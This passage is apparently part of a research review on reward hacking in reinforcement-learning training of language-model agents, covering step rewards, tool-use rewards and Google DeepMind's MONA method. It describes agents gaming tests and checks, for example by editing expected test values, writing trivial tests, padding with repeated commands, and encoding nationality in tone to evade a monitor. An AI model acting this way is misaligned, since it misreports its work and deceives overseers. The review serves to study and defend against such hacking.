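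The experiments covered only mathematics. On long agent tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, most groups could consist entirely of failed attempts, and training would then depend mostly on the step judge. In the software-repair study, an agent trained under those conditions learned to stall.

### Moving credit within an attempt

Step scores can also guide training without adding any reward. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, which dealt with repairing C and C++ programs that would not compile. There were no tests to run, so a patch earned 0 if the program still didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled, and 1 if a language model, Kimi-K2.5, also judged it equivalent to the developer's own fix.

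The same model scored each step, but only in attempts that compiled. These scores changed how strongly training adjusted each step, not the reward for the attempt. In an attempt with an above-average reward, step $i$ got the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i}{\bar{s}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score and $\bar{s}$ is the attempt's average, weighted by length. Three equally long steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. In a below-average attempt the order is reversed, so training discourages the worst step most. The weights always add up to the same total. As with shaping that preserves the best policy, an agent therefore can't make an attempt rank higher by adding steps that score well. A useless step with a high score can still get too much credit if it occurs in a successful attempt.

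The researchers continued training from one checkpoint with and without step scores, keeping the outcome reward the same. Accuracy on 400 test tasks was 53.0% with step scores and 48.0% without them. The average attempt took 17.0 steps with step scores and 23.5 without, whereas the trailer editor's attempts got longer. The grading instructions probably helped, since they penalised rereading a file and favoured running the compiler. Chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the accuracy gain ($p \approx 0.006$), but the researchers did only one training run of each kind. The shorter attempts are evidence against padding, although nobody counted step hacks.

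Outcome hacking was a more obvious problem. When Li and colleagues rewarded compilation alone, the share of patches that compiled rose sharply and then fell, while the share of correct repairs stagnated. They attribute this to shortcuts such as commenting out the faulty code. Their layered reward still gives such a patch half a point for compiling, which also makes it eligible for step scores.

The team also had people check 200 patches that Kimi-K2.5 had accepted. They judged 24 wrong, including 11 that only suppressed the error and 6 workarounds such as disabling a warning. Of the 50 accepted patches checked for each model, 5 were wrong with step scores and 6 without. This rare direct check found no sign that step scores make unearned passes more common, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest difference and not all the wrong patches were hacks.

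### Capped step rewards without a gate

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, kept step rewards even when the agent never gave a valid answer. They relied on programmatic checks and a cap instead of a gate. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, the program checked that a sentence the agent quoted really appeared in the source it cited, and that the agent's next search or answer matched it. The checks are "decoupled" because they don't depend on how training uses their scores. The total reward was

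$$R = wE + (1-w)P$$

where $E$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the total from the checks, which can't exceed 1. For the first 50 of 500 updates only outcomes counted. After that, the method drew $w$ at random between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts.

The cap stops an agent from earning more and more by adding turns, but it doesn't ensure that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one. If $w$ is 0.3, a wrong answer that passes every check earns 0.7, while a correct answer that passes none earns 0.3. This can happen whenever $w$ is below 0.5, which is about half the time.

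Even so, the combined reward did better than outcome rewards alone. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 60.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 57.7% for outcome-only training and 58.3% when a language model judged the steps. The model's average across five benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 48.0%, and a 9-billion-parameter model's average rose from 51.4% to 53.7%.

Rewarding the agent only for finding the evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant barely improved its score, from 46.8% before training to 47.3%. Adding the outcome reward raised it to 61.4%. So an accurate step reward can still fail to teach the task, because an agent can find the right evidence and still answer the question incorrectly.

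Xu and colleagues did not measure hacking, and their agents took at most five steps, which left little room for unnecessary ones. Some of the checks look easy to exploit. In mathematics, the program tested only whether the agent's equations were true, so an agent might gain reward by adding correct but irrelevant equations.

### When an outcome hack opens the gate

Counting step rewards only when the tests pass removes the incentive to hack step rewards in failed attempts. But an agent that changes the expected dates in the leap-year tests also passes, so it collects step rewards on top of its outcome reward. How much this extra reward matters depends on the other attempts in the group.

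Suppose an attempt that passes gets a reward of 1 plus its mean step score, an attempt that fails gets 0, and honest attempts that pass have a mean step score of 0.6. The table shows the advantage of one hacked attempt in a group of eight.

| Other attempts in the group | Hack's mean step score | Hack's advantage, outcome only | Hack's advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven failures | 0.9 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
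| One honest pass, six failures | 0.9 | +1.73 | +1.92 |
| One honest pass, six failures | 0.2 | +1.73 | +1.38 |
| Seven honest passes | 0.9 | 0 | +2.65 |
| Seven honest passes | 0.2 | 0 | −2.65 |

If the hack is the only attempt that passes, GRPO's normalisation cancels out the extra reward. When most attempts fail, a hack with a low step score still scores far above the failures. The gate can only add reward, so it can't discourage the hack the way the Qwen Team's penalty could.

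The step judge matters most when every attempt in a group passes. The agent then learns nothing from an outcome reward, but a gated reward can push it strongly towards or away from hacking. *ReCode* (2025), which gates a score for reasoning in this way, presents the ability to keep learning from such groups as an advantage, but it is an advantage only if the judge scores honest attempts higher than hacks. A judge that sees the agent edit the tests would probably score that turn low. A copied official fix is harder to catch because it can look like an unusually efficient repair, without the detours that lower an honest attempt's score.

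False passes are common enough to matter. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that 8.82% of the rewarded attempts in one coding experiment were false passes. An audit confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.57% of these, or about 4% of all rewarded attempts. The rest included adequate code that a faulty stricter test had rejected. The model was rewarded for false passes but did not learn to seek them out.

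*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that whether a model learns to exploit a faulty check depends on whether it can trigger the fault. In one experiment it describes, training with a check that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A fault that worked only half the time went unexploited. An agent that can edit its own tests can trigger a fault reliably, and a gate would then add step reward each time. None of the gating experiments compared the number of outcome hacks with and without a gate on tasks where the agent can edit its tests.

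*Intern-S2-Preview* uses step feedback only to reduce credit, so it adds no reward to attempts that pass by hacking. Its penalties for faulty messages, such as invalid tool calls, apply only when an attempt succeeds. Failed attempts keep their full negative advantage, so a faulty message never weakens the training signal from a failure. However, editing the test file is a valid tool call, so the developer would still need a rule that forbids it.

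## Rewards for using tools

A tool call can be valid and still contribute nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched for the answer. OpenAI traced this "calculator hacking" to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used simulated conversations to forecast that a later model, GPT-5.4, would do the same in 1.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses. The rate in real traffic was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

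A developer who wants an agent to use tools well can reward the form of its calls, reward what each call achieves, or penalise known abuses. The form of a call is easier to fake than its measured effect, but the clearest results so far from rewarding effects come from short tasks with checkable answers. Penalties work on the abuses a developer has listed, though a badly designed penalty can teach an agent to stop using its tools.

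### Searches the agent ignores

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that answer questions by consulting several sources, such as a web search engine, a page reader and a knowledge graph. Developers usually train these agents with the reward

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks that the tool calls and other parts of the response are well formed, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ checks the final answer. Neither depends on whether the agent used what it found. A model that already knows the answer can run a search, ignore the results and still get full reward. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking: the agent earns high reward for well-formed calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Despite the name, it is mostly outcome hacking. As with a copied bug fix,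 the answer may be right even though the agent didn't do the work.

The researchers looked for two signs of it. One was a collapse in the variety of tools, which they measured with the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

where $K$ is the number of tools and $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. The result is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. In DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained on format and answers, the entropy fell during training. When the team retrained DeepResearcher with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the page reader, which gives an entropy of about 0.2. The agent kept searching but rarely opened a page.

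To test for the other sign, the team replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" but kept the format. DeepResearcher continued as if the search had worked, writing that it had found the information and would now check something else. An agent trained with Proof-of-Use noted that the response was unhelpful and tried another tool.

The corrupted response is much better evidence than the entropy that the agent ignores what its tools return. An agent may favour web search because the short extracts in the results usually contain the answer, so a narrow choice of tools doesn't show that it ignores their output. But the paper gives only one shortened example of a corrupted response, and it calls the pattern consistent without counting how often it occurred, so there is no hacking rate. To estimate one, someone could corrupt the tool responses in a large sample of attempts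 and count how often the final answer stayed the same.

The reward could produce this habit. GRPO credits every call in a successful attempt equally, so if most of the early successes include web search, the agent learns to use it more often. Nothing in the reward favours the tools that the agent has neglected.

### Tying the answer to the evidence

Proof-of-Use gives every search result an ID. After each tool response, the agent has to state whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the results it will rely on. A step earns +1 if this statement is well formed, the verdict and citations are consistent, and the cited IDs exist. Otherwise it earns −1. The reward checks only form, so an agent could earn +1 by citing any result on the list.

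A second reward tests whether the agent's judgment of its search results depends on their content. The method picks one correctly formatted step at random, alters the search results and measures the change in the agent's probability of calling them helpful. If the agent had called them helpful, the method replaces the cited text with text about something else and rewards a fall in the probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, while an agent that ignores the text stays at 0.9 and earns nothing. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the method inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model and rewards a rise.

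This reward measures a real effect on the verdict rather than on the answer, so an agent could learn to recognise text on the right topic and still answer from memory. The inserted passage doesn't have to be true, so the reward trains the agent to notice relevance rather than check facts.

The last reward concerns the answer:

$$R_a = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,C$$

Here $S$ is a judge's score for how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and $C$ is a score for correctness. The weight $\alpha$ shrinks as the model's average accuracy rises. The trailer-editing researchers also phased out their judge, but on a fixed schedule.

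The total reward is the average of the three parts, with no gate. Once $\alpha$ has fallen almost to zero, a wrong answer with perfect citations and an evidence score of 0.7 earns about 0.57, while a right answer without any search earns about 0.33. That ordering suits a method meant to make agents do research, but it also means that a failed attempt can earn a good deal of reward for its citations and evidence.

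Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and tested it on seven sets of questions, two of which resembled its training data. The table weights the seven sets equally. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

| Agent | Average F1 | Average score from a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, original tools | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| DeepResearcher, more tools | 52.6 | 60.2 |
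| Proof-of-Use | 57.2 | 67.4 |

Extra tools made DeepResearcher slightly worse, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use did better and spread its calls more evenly. It was also less easily distracted by an irrelevant tool, which lowered its score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9 and DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8. F1 is the safer measure of the improvement, because the Proof-of-Use agent had also trained on a model judge's scores for correctness.

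The agents differed in more than their rewards. Before RL, the Proof-of-Use agent learned from research trajectories written by GPT-5. That training alone produced a weak agent, with an average judge score of 41.9, so RL mattered. But the comparison doesn't show how well DeepResearcher's rewards would have worked from the same starting point. The Proof-of-Use agent's higher scores and more varied calls are consistent with less tool-call hacking, but the study didn't measure how often either agent ignored the results of its tool calls.

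### Scoring a call by what it changes

*TACO* measures a call's effect on the answer itself. Its agents answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Just before a tool call, the method interrupts the model's reasoning and makes it give an answer. It does this again once the model has seen the result and reasoned about it. These interruptions are called probes. Each probe answer scores +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none, and the value of the call is

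$$\Delta = r(a_{\text{after}}) - r(a_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the question is which route number a distant bus displays, and the right answer is 339.

| Call | Answer before | Answer after | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful: enlarges the sign | 389 (−1) | 339 (+1) | +2 | 0 |
| Useless: the agent could already read it | 339 (+1) | 339 (+1) | 0 | +2 |
| Useless: the crop is too blurred | 389 (−1) | 389 (−1) | 0 | −2 |
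| Misleading: enlarges another bus | 339 (+1) | 112 (−1) | −2 | 0 |

The last column shows an alternative that the researchers tested, which adds the two scores. The sum is the same for a helpful call and a misleading one, and the agent gets the most reward for a call it didn't need.

Adding the scores also encourages what *TACO* calls probe hacking. A probe tends to copy any conclusion the model has already written, and the agent can exploit this by writing its guess early in its reasoning. If the guess is right, both probes repeat it and the agent earns reward twice, even though the tool contributed nothing. Subtracting the scores removes this gain, because an early guess raises both by the same amount.

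The model averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks when trained with the sum and 72.0% when trained with the difference. With the sum, its reward for final answers rose fastest at first, then levelled off and finished below that of ordinary GRPO. The paper interprets the early rise as probe hacking. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the curve tracks final answers, not the probes. Counting how often the model committed to an answer before its tool call would have been more convincing.

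Subtraction may also create the opposite incentive. An agent that can already read 339 earns nothing for enlarging the sign, but if it first writes 389, enlarges the sign and then writes 339, it earns +2. The proof in *TACO* doesn't rule this out because it covers only changes that move both probe scores equally. The theorem on potential-based rewards doesn't rule it out either, because it requires every attempt to start from the same potential, and here the starting value depends on what the agent wrote before the call. The researchers limit the possible damage by weighting call values at 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer, but they don't test whether agents learn to withhold answers they could already give.

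The method also changes which parts of an attempt get credit for the final answer. If a call was unnecessary, only the reasoning before it gets credit. If a call was misleading, the method penalizes the call and what followed. If the answer was wrong both before and after the call, the method doesn't penalize the call, so that the agent keeps trying tools on hard questions. Without these rules, the five-benchmark average fell to 70.0%. With the full method, responses became about 11% shorter during training, whereas the trailer-editing agent's tool calls multiplied. The shorter responses suggest less padding, although nobody counted unnecessary crops.

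Nearly all of these tasks needed only one call. If an agent makes ten, the second probe comes after the tenth, so all ten share one score, and nine useless calls can get the same score as the one that helped. The method also needs a reliable check. For the leap-year bug, a developer could run the tests before and after each turn, but most turns would score zero because the tests fail until the bug is fixed. The turn in which an agent changed the expected dates would score +2, since the tests would then pass.

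### Re-running a test to look persistent

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewards coding agents for completing stages of a plan, because many useful steps in coding have no immediate effect on the result. The agent first explores the task and writes the plan, with stages such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. A language model translates the plan into Lean and adds formal conditions that must hold before and after each stage. Another model then assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a model judges the rest, such as whether an edit addresses the cause of the bug.

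Lean can combine these conditions rigorously, but it can't make the judge's verdicts correct. One condition requires repeated attempts to fix the code, but the agent may be able to satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. This is almost the same step hack as in the leap-year example.

The remedy is a set of six symbolic rules, which code can check without a judge's opinion. They penalise:

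- running the same command a third time in a row
- repeating a command within a stage without having changed anything
- commands that do nothing, such as a timed pause
- shell commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- turns without any action, except the last

The rules, like the trajectory monitor in *The Verification Horizon*, can only subtract reward, so an agent gains nothing by adding steps that obey them. The reward for a step depends on whether the attempt passed, whether the judge and the code accepted the step's stage, and whether the step broke a rule.

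| Attempt | Stage accepted? | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for a step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Yes | 1.5 | −1 |
| Passes | No | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Yes | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | No | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The stage rewards and penalties apply only when every attempt in a group fails or at least 75% pass. In other groups, each step gets only the outcome reward.

The penalty for repeating a step is large in a successful attempt but small in a failed one. In a failed attempt, an honest step in a rejected stage earns −1.2. If re-running a test gets the judge to accept the stage, the repeated step earns −1 and the other steps earn −0.8. The hack could therefore still raise the agent's reward when every attempt fails.

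The penalties seem to have worked. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 steps with and without them. The model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 49.4% after training without the penalties, and 56.0% after training with them. The agent trained without penalties also learned to print fixed text and repeat commands that changed nothing. It issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with penalties, which showed almost no such repetition.

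These figures count behaviours, not hacked trajectories, and the count of repeated commands includes only those the rules detect. An agent could avoid the rules against repetition by changing a comment before each re-run. The rules can also punish ordinary work, such as pausing while a slow program starts. The study didn't measure outcome hacking.

The researchers checked the grading separately by having Claude Fable 5.1 review 5,912 stage rewards from training. It disagreed with 4.84% of them, mainly because the judge sometimes saw only part of a long record. This error rate is low overall, but it could be much higher among stages where the agent was trying to look busy.

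### When fewer calls earn more

A penalty on the number of tool calls can backfire, as ScienceOne AI found in *S1-VL* (2026) when training another agent to crop and enlarge images. Half of the original reward was for a correct answer, 30% was for consistent reasoning and 20% was for efficiency. An attempt with no calls or one call got the full efficiency score, and each further call lowered that score. The model learned never to call a tool, because making no calls still earned full marks for efficiency and made the consistency score easier to earn, since a judge also checked any crop the model made.

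The developers changed the efficiency score so that making no calls earned zero and making one call earned the maximum, then added a bonus for using a tool at all. Each part had a weight of 0.1, so one call was worth 0.2 more than none. This stopped the model from abandoning its tools, but it also brought back a reward for using them whether or not they were needed. The model can still gain by cropping an image it could read unaided, because the judge checks whether the crop contains enough information to answer the question, not whether the model needed it. *S1-VL* doesn't report how many crops were unnecessary.

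Measuring the effect of a call avoids both problems, because a pointless crop has no effect and an agent that answers directly receives no penalty. When the effect is hard to measure, the better penalties target specific actions that rarely help. The rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* let an agent run as many useful tests as it needs, whereas the original efficiency score in *S1-VL* penalized every call after the first.

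## Rewarding each step on approval instead of results

A rule that checks one action at a time, such as a penalty for repeating a command, can miss a hack that an agent sets up in one turn and is rewarded for in a later one. To address this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It rewards each step according to how useful an overseer (a person or a model) expects it to be, and gives the step no credit for rewards that arrive later. In three small environments, agents trained with ordinary RL learned to hack the reward, while agents trained with MONA did not. But the tests with language models had only two steps, and nobody appears to have published a test on long agent tasks.

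### Hacks that need several steps

A single-step hack earns a high reward through one undesired action, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the reply. A multi-step hack takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone.

Suppose the agent with the leap-year bug knows a judge would object to any change in the tests' expected dates. In turn 12 it moves those dates into a separate data file, which looks like tidying. In turn 30 it regenerates the file from the library's current output, which looks like routine maintenance. The tests now pass because they compare the library's wrong dates with themselves. The agent gained nothing immediately from the edit in turn 12, but the one in turn 30 would not have worked without it.

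Scoring each step doesn't remove the incentive for the tidying at turn 12. Both the outcome and process versions of GRPO credit turn 12 with later rewards, so training reinforces the tidying for what it made possible. A judge who finds turn 12 slightly odd can give it a low score, but a large enough later reward will outweigh that score. Farquhar and colleagues argue that using step scores this way encourages an agent to find a process that looks good and also ends in a high reward, which can make a hack harder to notice.

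They expect multi-step hacks to be more dangerous than single-step ones. A sequence of steps offers many more ways to cheat, and early steps can damage the checks that developers rely on later. An agent can also move gradually into situations no human has seen before, where an overseer has little basis for judging its actions.

### Credit for one step at a time

In ordinary RL, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

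$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount. The sum over later steps is what gives turn 12 its credit. MONA drops the sum and maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the reward the step earns immediately, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The optimization is called "myopic" because it ignores later rewards. The overseer does think ahead, so the approval is called "non-myopic". To train a language model this way, the developer collects attempts as usual, splits each one into one-step episodes and runs an ordinary RL update on them.

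In the bug fix, $r^I$ would be zero until the tests ran, so approval would be the only reward on nearly every turn. The reward for turn 12 would depend only on how the overseer rated rearranging test data while the bug was still there. The overseer wouldn't have to recognise the hack, only to think that looking for the fault was a better use of the turn. MONA also never adds up approval across turns, so an agent can't raise its reward by taking more turns.

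MONA does less to prevent the agent's action at turn 30. If the data file already exists and the tests run straight after the agent regenerates it, the agent is rewarded immediately. MONA removes the incentive to create such an opportunity, but the agent still has a reason to use one that already exists. The paper formalizes this with a causal diagram, in which the agent has an incentive at each step to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still gain by making the current step look better to the overseer than it is.

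Approval-based training is older than MONA. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) tested a related method in simulated 3D environments, where standard RL agents tampered with their feedback and the approval-trained agents avoided doing so. The method's proof assumes that tampering affects all the approver's answers equally.

### Tests that are trivial to pass

Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment imitates a case where a developer can't fully check an agent's work and relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gets a short Python problem described in words. In the first step it writes ten tests, and in the second it writes code to pass them.

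Another copy of the same model rates the tests from 0 to 1. Its instructions are to check whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The code's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test reward has a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

Both training methods used exactly the same rewards, and differed only in whether the code reward also counted towards the test-writing step. With some invented scores, the weights in the paper and no discounting, the difference looks like this:

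| Tests the agent writes | Test reward | Code reward | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary RL | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Under ordinary RL the trivial tests win easily, even though the rater likes them less. Under MONA the rater's small preference decides the matter.

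After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code than at the start, but the ordinary RL agent's tests had already become narrower. One problem required a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. None of the ordinary agent's ten tests used more than one word. The MONA agent's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

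By about step 500, the ordinary RL agent was openly hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the call to Python's sorting function shortened the code by eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016 points. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

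The researchers trained ten agents with each method. The agents trained with ordinary RL ended with higher measured reward than those trained with MONA, but scored lower on tests they never saw. The paper plots these scores as curves without giving final values, and it doesn't count hacked attempts, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not how often the agents hacked.

The researchers also had to adjust the setting before any hacking appeared. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for RL to improve it. *MONA three month later*, the team's follow-up post, adds that in early versions the model rarely tried to hack and both methods produced safe agents. The final version fairly tests what each method does with a hack the agent has discovered, but it gives little indication of how often agents would discover one.

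### Why didn't the MONA agent write trivial tests too?

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) objected to Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, that ten copies of a correct test would satisfy everything in the rater's instructions. If trivial tests earn full marks in the first step, an agent trained only on each step's reward has no reason to avoid them.

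Lindner answered that a rater that looked only at correctness would score trivial and thorough tests the same, so training wouldn't push the agent towards either. Lindner added that the actual rater, a language model, probably gave some extra credit for thoroughness without being told to. Lindner thinks a human overseer would similarly find ten identical tests odd, even without seeing what they were for. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

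The first answer is too generous, because simple tests are also easier to get right. The rater's instructions gave 1 point to a valid, correct test and 0.3 to one with the wrong expected output, and the MONA agent's more ambitious tests contained such mistakes. A rater that scored only correctness would have slightly favoured easy tests, and MONA would have trained the agent to write them. The comparison between the two methods is still sound, because the same rater scored both agents. But MONA protects against a set-up step only when the overseer rates that step no higher than the honest alternative.

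Single-step hacks were also still possible. In the second step, an agent could write code that checked for each test input and returned the expected output, without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this happened sometimes, and more often under ordinary RL. The developers had anticipated this hack, so they were able to remove the incentive for it with the length penalty.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

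The second experiment gave the agent a reason to deceive a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

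The MONA agents scored about that much. The ordinary RL agents scored higher, even though they hardly ever triggered the monitor. They had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh applicants, who were always accepted. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only that word to "English", the summary described her as having very little disposable income.

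Changing the nationality on all the applications sharply reduced the ordinary RL agents' scores but left the MONA agents' scores about the same. This is stronger evidence than the high score alone because it shows that the ordinary RL agents relied on nationality to make their decisions. The result held across five training runs for each method.

The agent learned to encode nationality because the summary received credit for the later decision. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. When the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign in one experiment, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, the results were almost the same. According to *MONA three month later*, earlier safety training had probably made Gemini reluctant to name nationality, so a change of tone was easier to learn.

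### Why the overseer can't wait for the result

The overseer has to approve each step based on how good it seems in advance. If the overseer waited to see how the attempt ended, its approval would again reward steps for the outcome. In the leap-year example, turn 12 would be rewarded again once the overseer saw the tests pass. This requirement rules out PRMs learned from outcomes, such as AgentPRM.

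Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by keeping the one-step training but changing the approval. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary-writing step earned the reward for that decision. The hacking came back, as the agent encoded nationality in the tone of the summary and the frozen model's decisions followed it. The agent had no reason to help its own later step, but it could still earn reward by influencing another model.

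The paper ranks six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The last column gives the weakness that each one leaves.

| How the overseer judges a step | What the agent could still exploit |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task from there | Errors in the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps that only look useful |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster expects to succeed but doesn't report |
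| Finishes the task from there and checks the result | Hacks that the overseer can be led to complete |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real | Any hack, as in ordinary RL |

The main experiments used the second method, and the frozen loan officer is an example of the fourth. Nobody has compared all six in a realistic task, so the order is based mostly on argument.

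In a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah answered readers' questions about agents that operate a computer. They recommended a small exception, which was to show the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. They thought this was safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be the error message from a command, but not the final test report.

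### How far back should credit go?

Scoring steps and limiting how far rewards travel back are separate design choices. GRPO's process version scores steps but doesn't limit how far rewards travel back. Unlike MONA, *T1* (2026), a report on agents that work in a command-line terminal, uses no per-turn rewards and passes the final reward back over the whole task without discounting. Its main defence against hacking is to reject, before training starts, tasks that agents could game. The usual training of chatbots on human ratings is much closer to MONA, because each reply gets its own rating.

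Farquhar and colleagues also tested horizons longer than one step but shorter than the whole task, using Camera Dropbox, a toy game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01, so an agent can earn nearly twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in.

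The researchers calculated approval from how good each position was for an agent that played as intended. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon led to the intended behaviour, and long horizons led to the hack. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

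The researchers then made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more moves. Agents could now use longer horizons without learning the hack. But a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack in a real task takes, and would have to choose a short horizon to be safe.

An agent with a longer horizon doesn't always get more reward. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which an agent with a one-step horizon gains 91 points and one with a two-step horizon loses 91. A short horizon also doesn't prevent every multi-step hack, since the first steps of a hack may happen to bring immediate reward.

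In the camera game, the team used MONA to train an agent that always hacked at the start. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. The change in incentives was enough to remove an existing habit, so MONA's success there can't be explained just by agents never trying the hack.

### The camera game with a learned overseer

An overseer in a real task would have to estimate how good a position is. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) tested this by replacing the perfect approval with a learned one. For each move, one classifier estimated the probability that the agent would later behave as intended, and another estimated the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

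| Training | Games hacked | Games played as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from results that DeepMind released. Heath checked them but didn't repeat the training, so they aren't an independent replication. They do include a direct count of outcome hacking, which the other MONA experiments lack.

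The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent had less than 1/500 of the original training and usually failed at the task. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and longer training could teach it either to do the task or to hack. Most of the set-ups were also run only once.

The learned approval is also a flawed test of MONA, which is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the hack. One classifier learned to predict hacks from past games, so somebody had to know which games were hacked. A longer run with the same classifiers would show whether they could guide an agent to the hole, but not whether MONA works when nobody has labelled the hack in advance.

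### What the agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns a strategy only if the overseer can see the point of each step. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. MONA would probably never have reinforced that move. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because most tasks, unlike Go, lack a perfect reward. When the reward may be wrong, an overseer who can't follow a strategy can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits an error in the reward.

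Steven Byrnes, in the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, rules out MONA mainly because he thinks it limits capability too much. The MONA paper partly answers this with a proof that MONA can improve on an expert. If the approval for each step equals the future reward that the expert would earn from there, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. The proof assumes that the overseer can calculate this future reward exactly, but estimating it is most of the difficulty at, for example, turn 12 of a forty-turn bug fix.

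A reader of the blog post raised a more immediate worry, that the agent would learn actions that please the judge and accomplish nothing. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see that click in the history, approve going back, and be unlikely to repeat the mistake straight away. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expected the agent to be inefficient but not useless.

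The trailer-editing experiment suggests that this is too optimistic for automated judges. Each step score in that experiment also counted only towards its own turn, yet the agent learned to inspect clip after clip until its budget ran out. Every inspection was a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent. The experiment wasn't a test of MONA, because the agent also received an outcome reward for whole attempts, but removing that reward would have taken away the agent's main incentive to finish.

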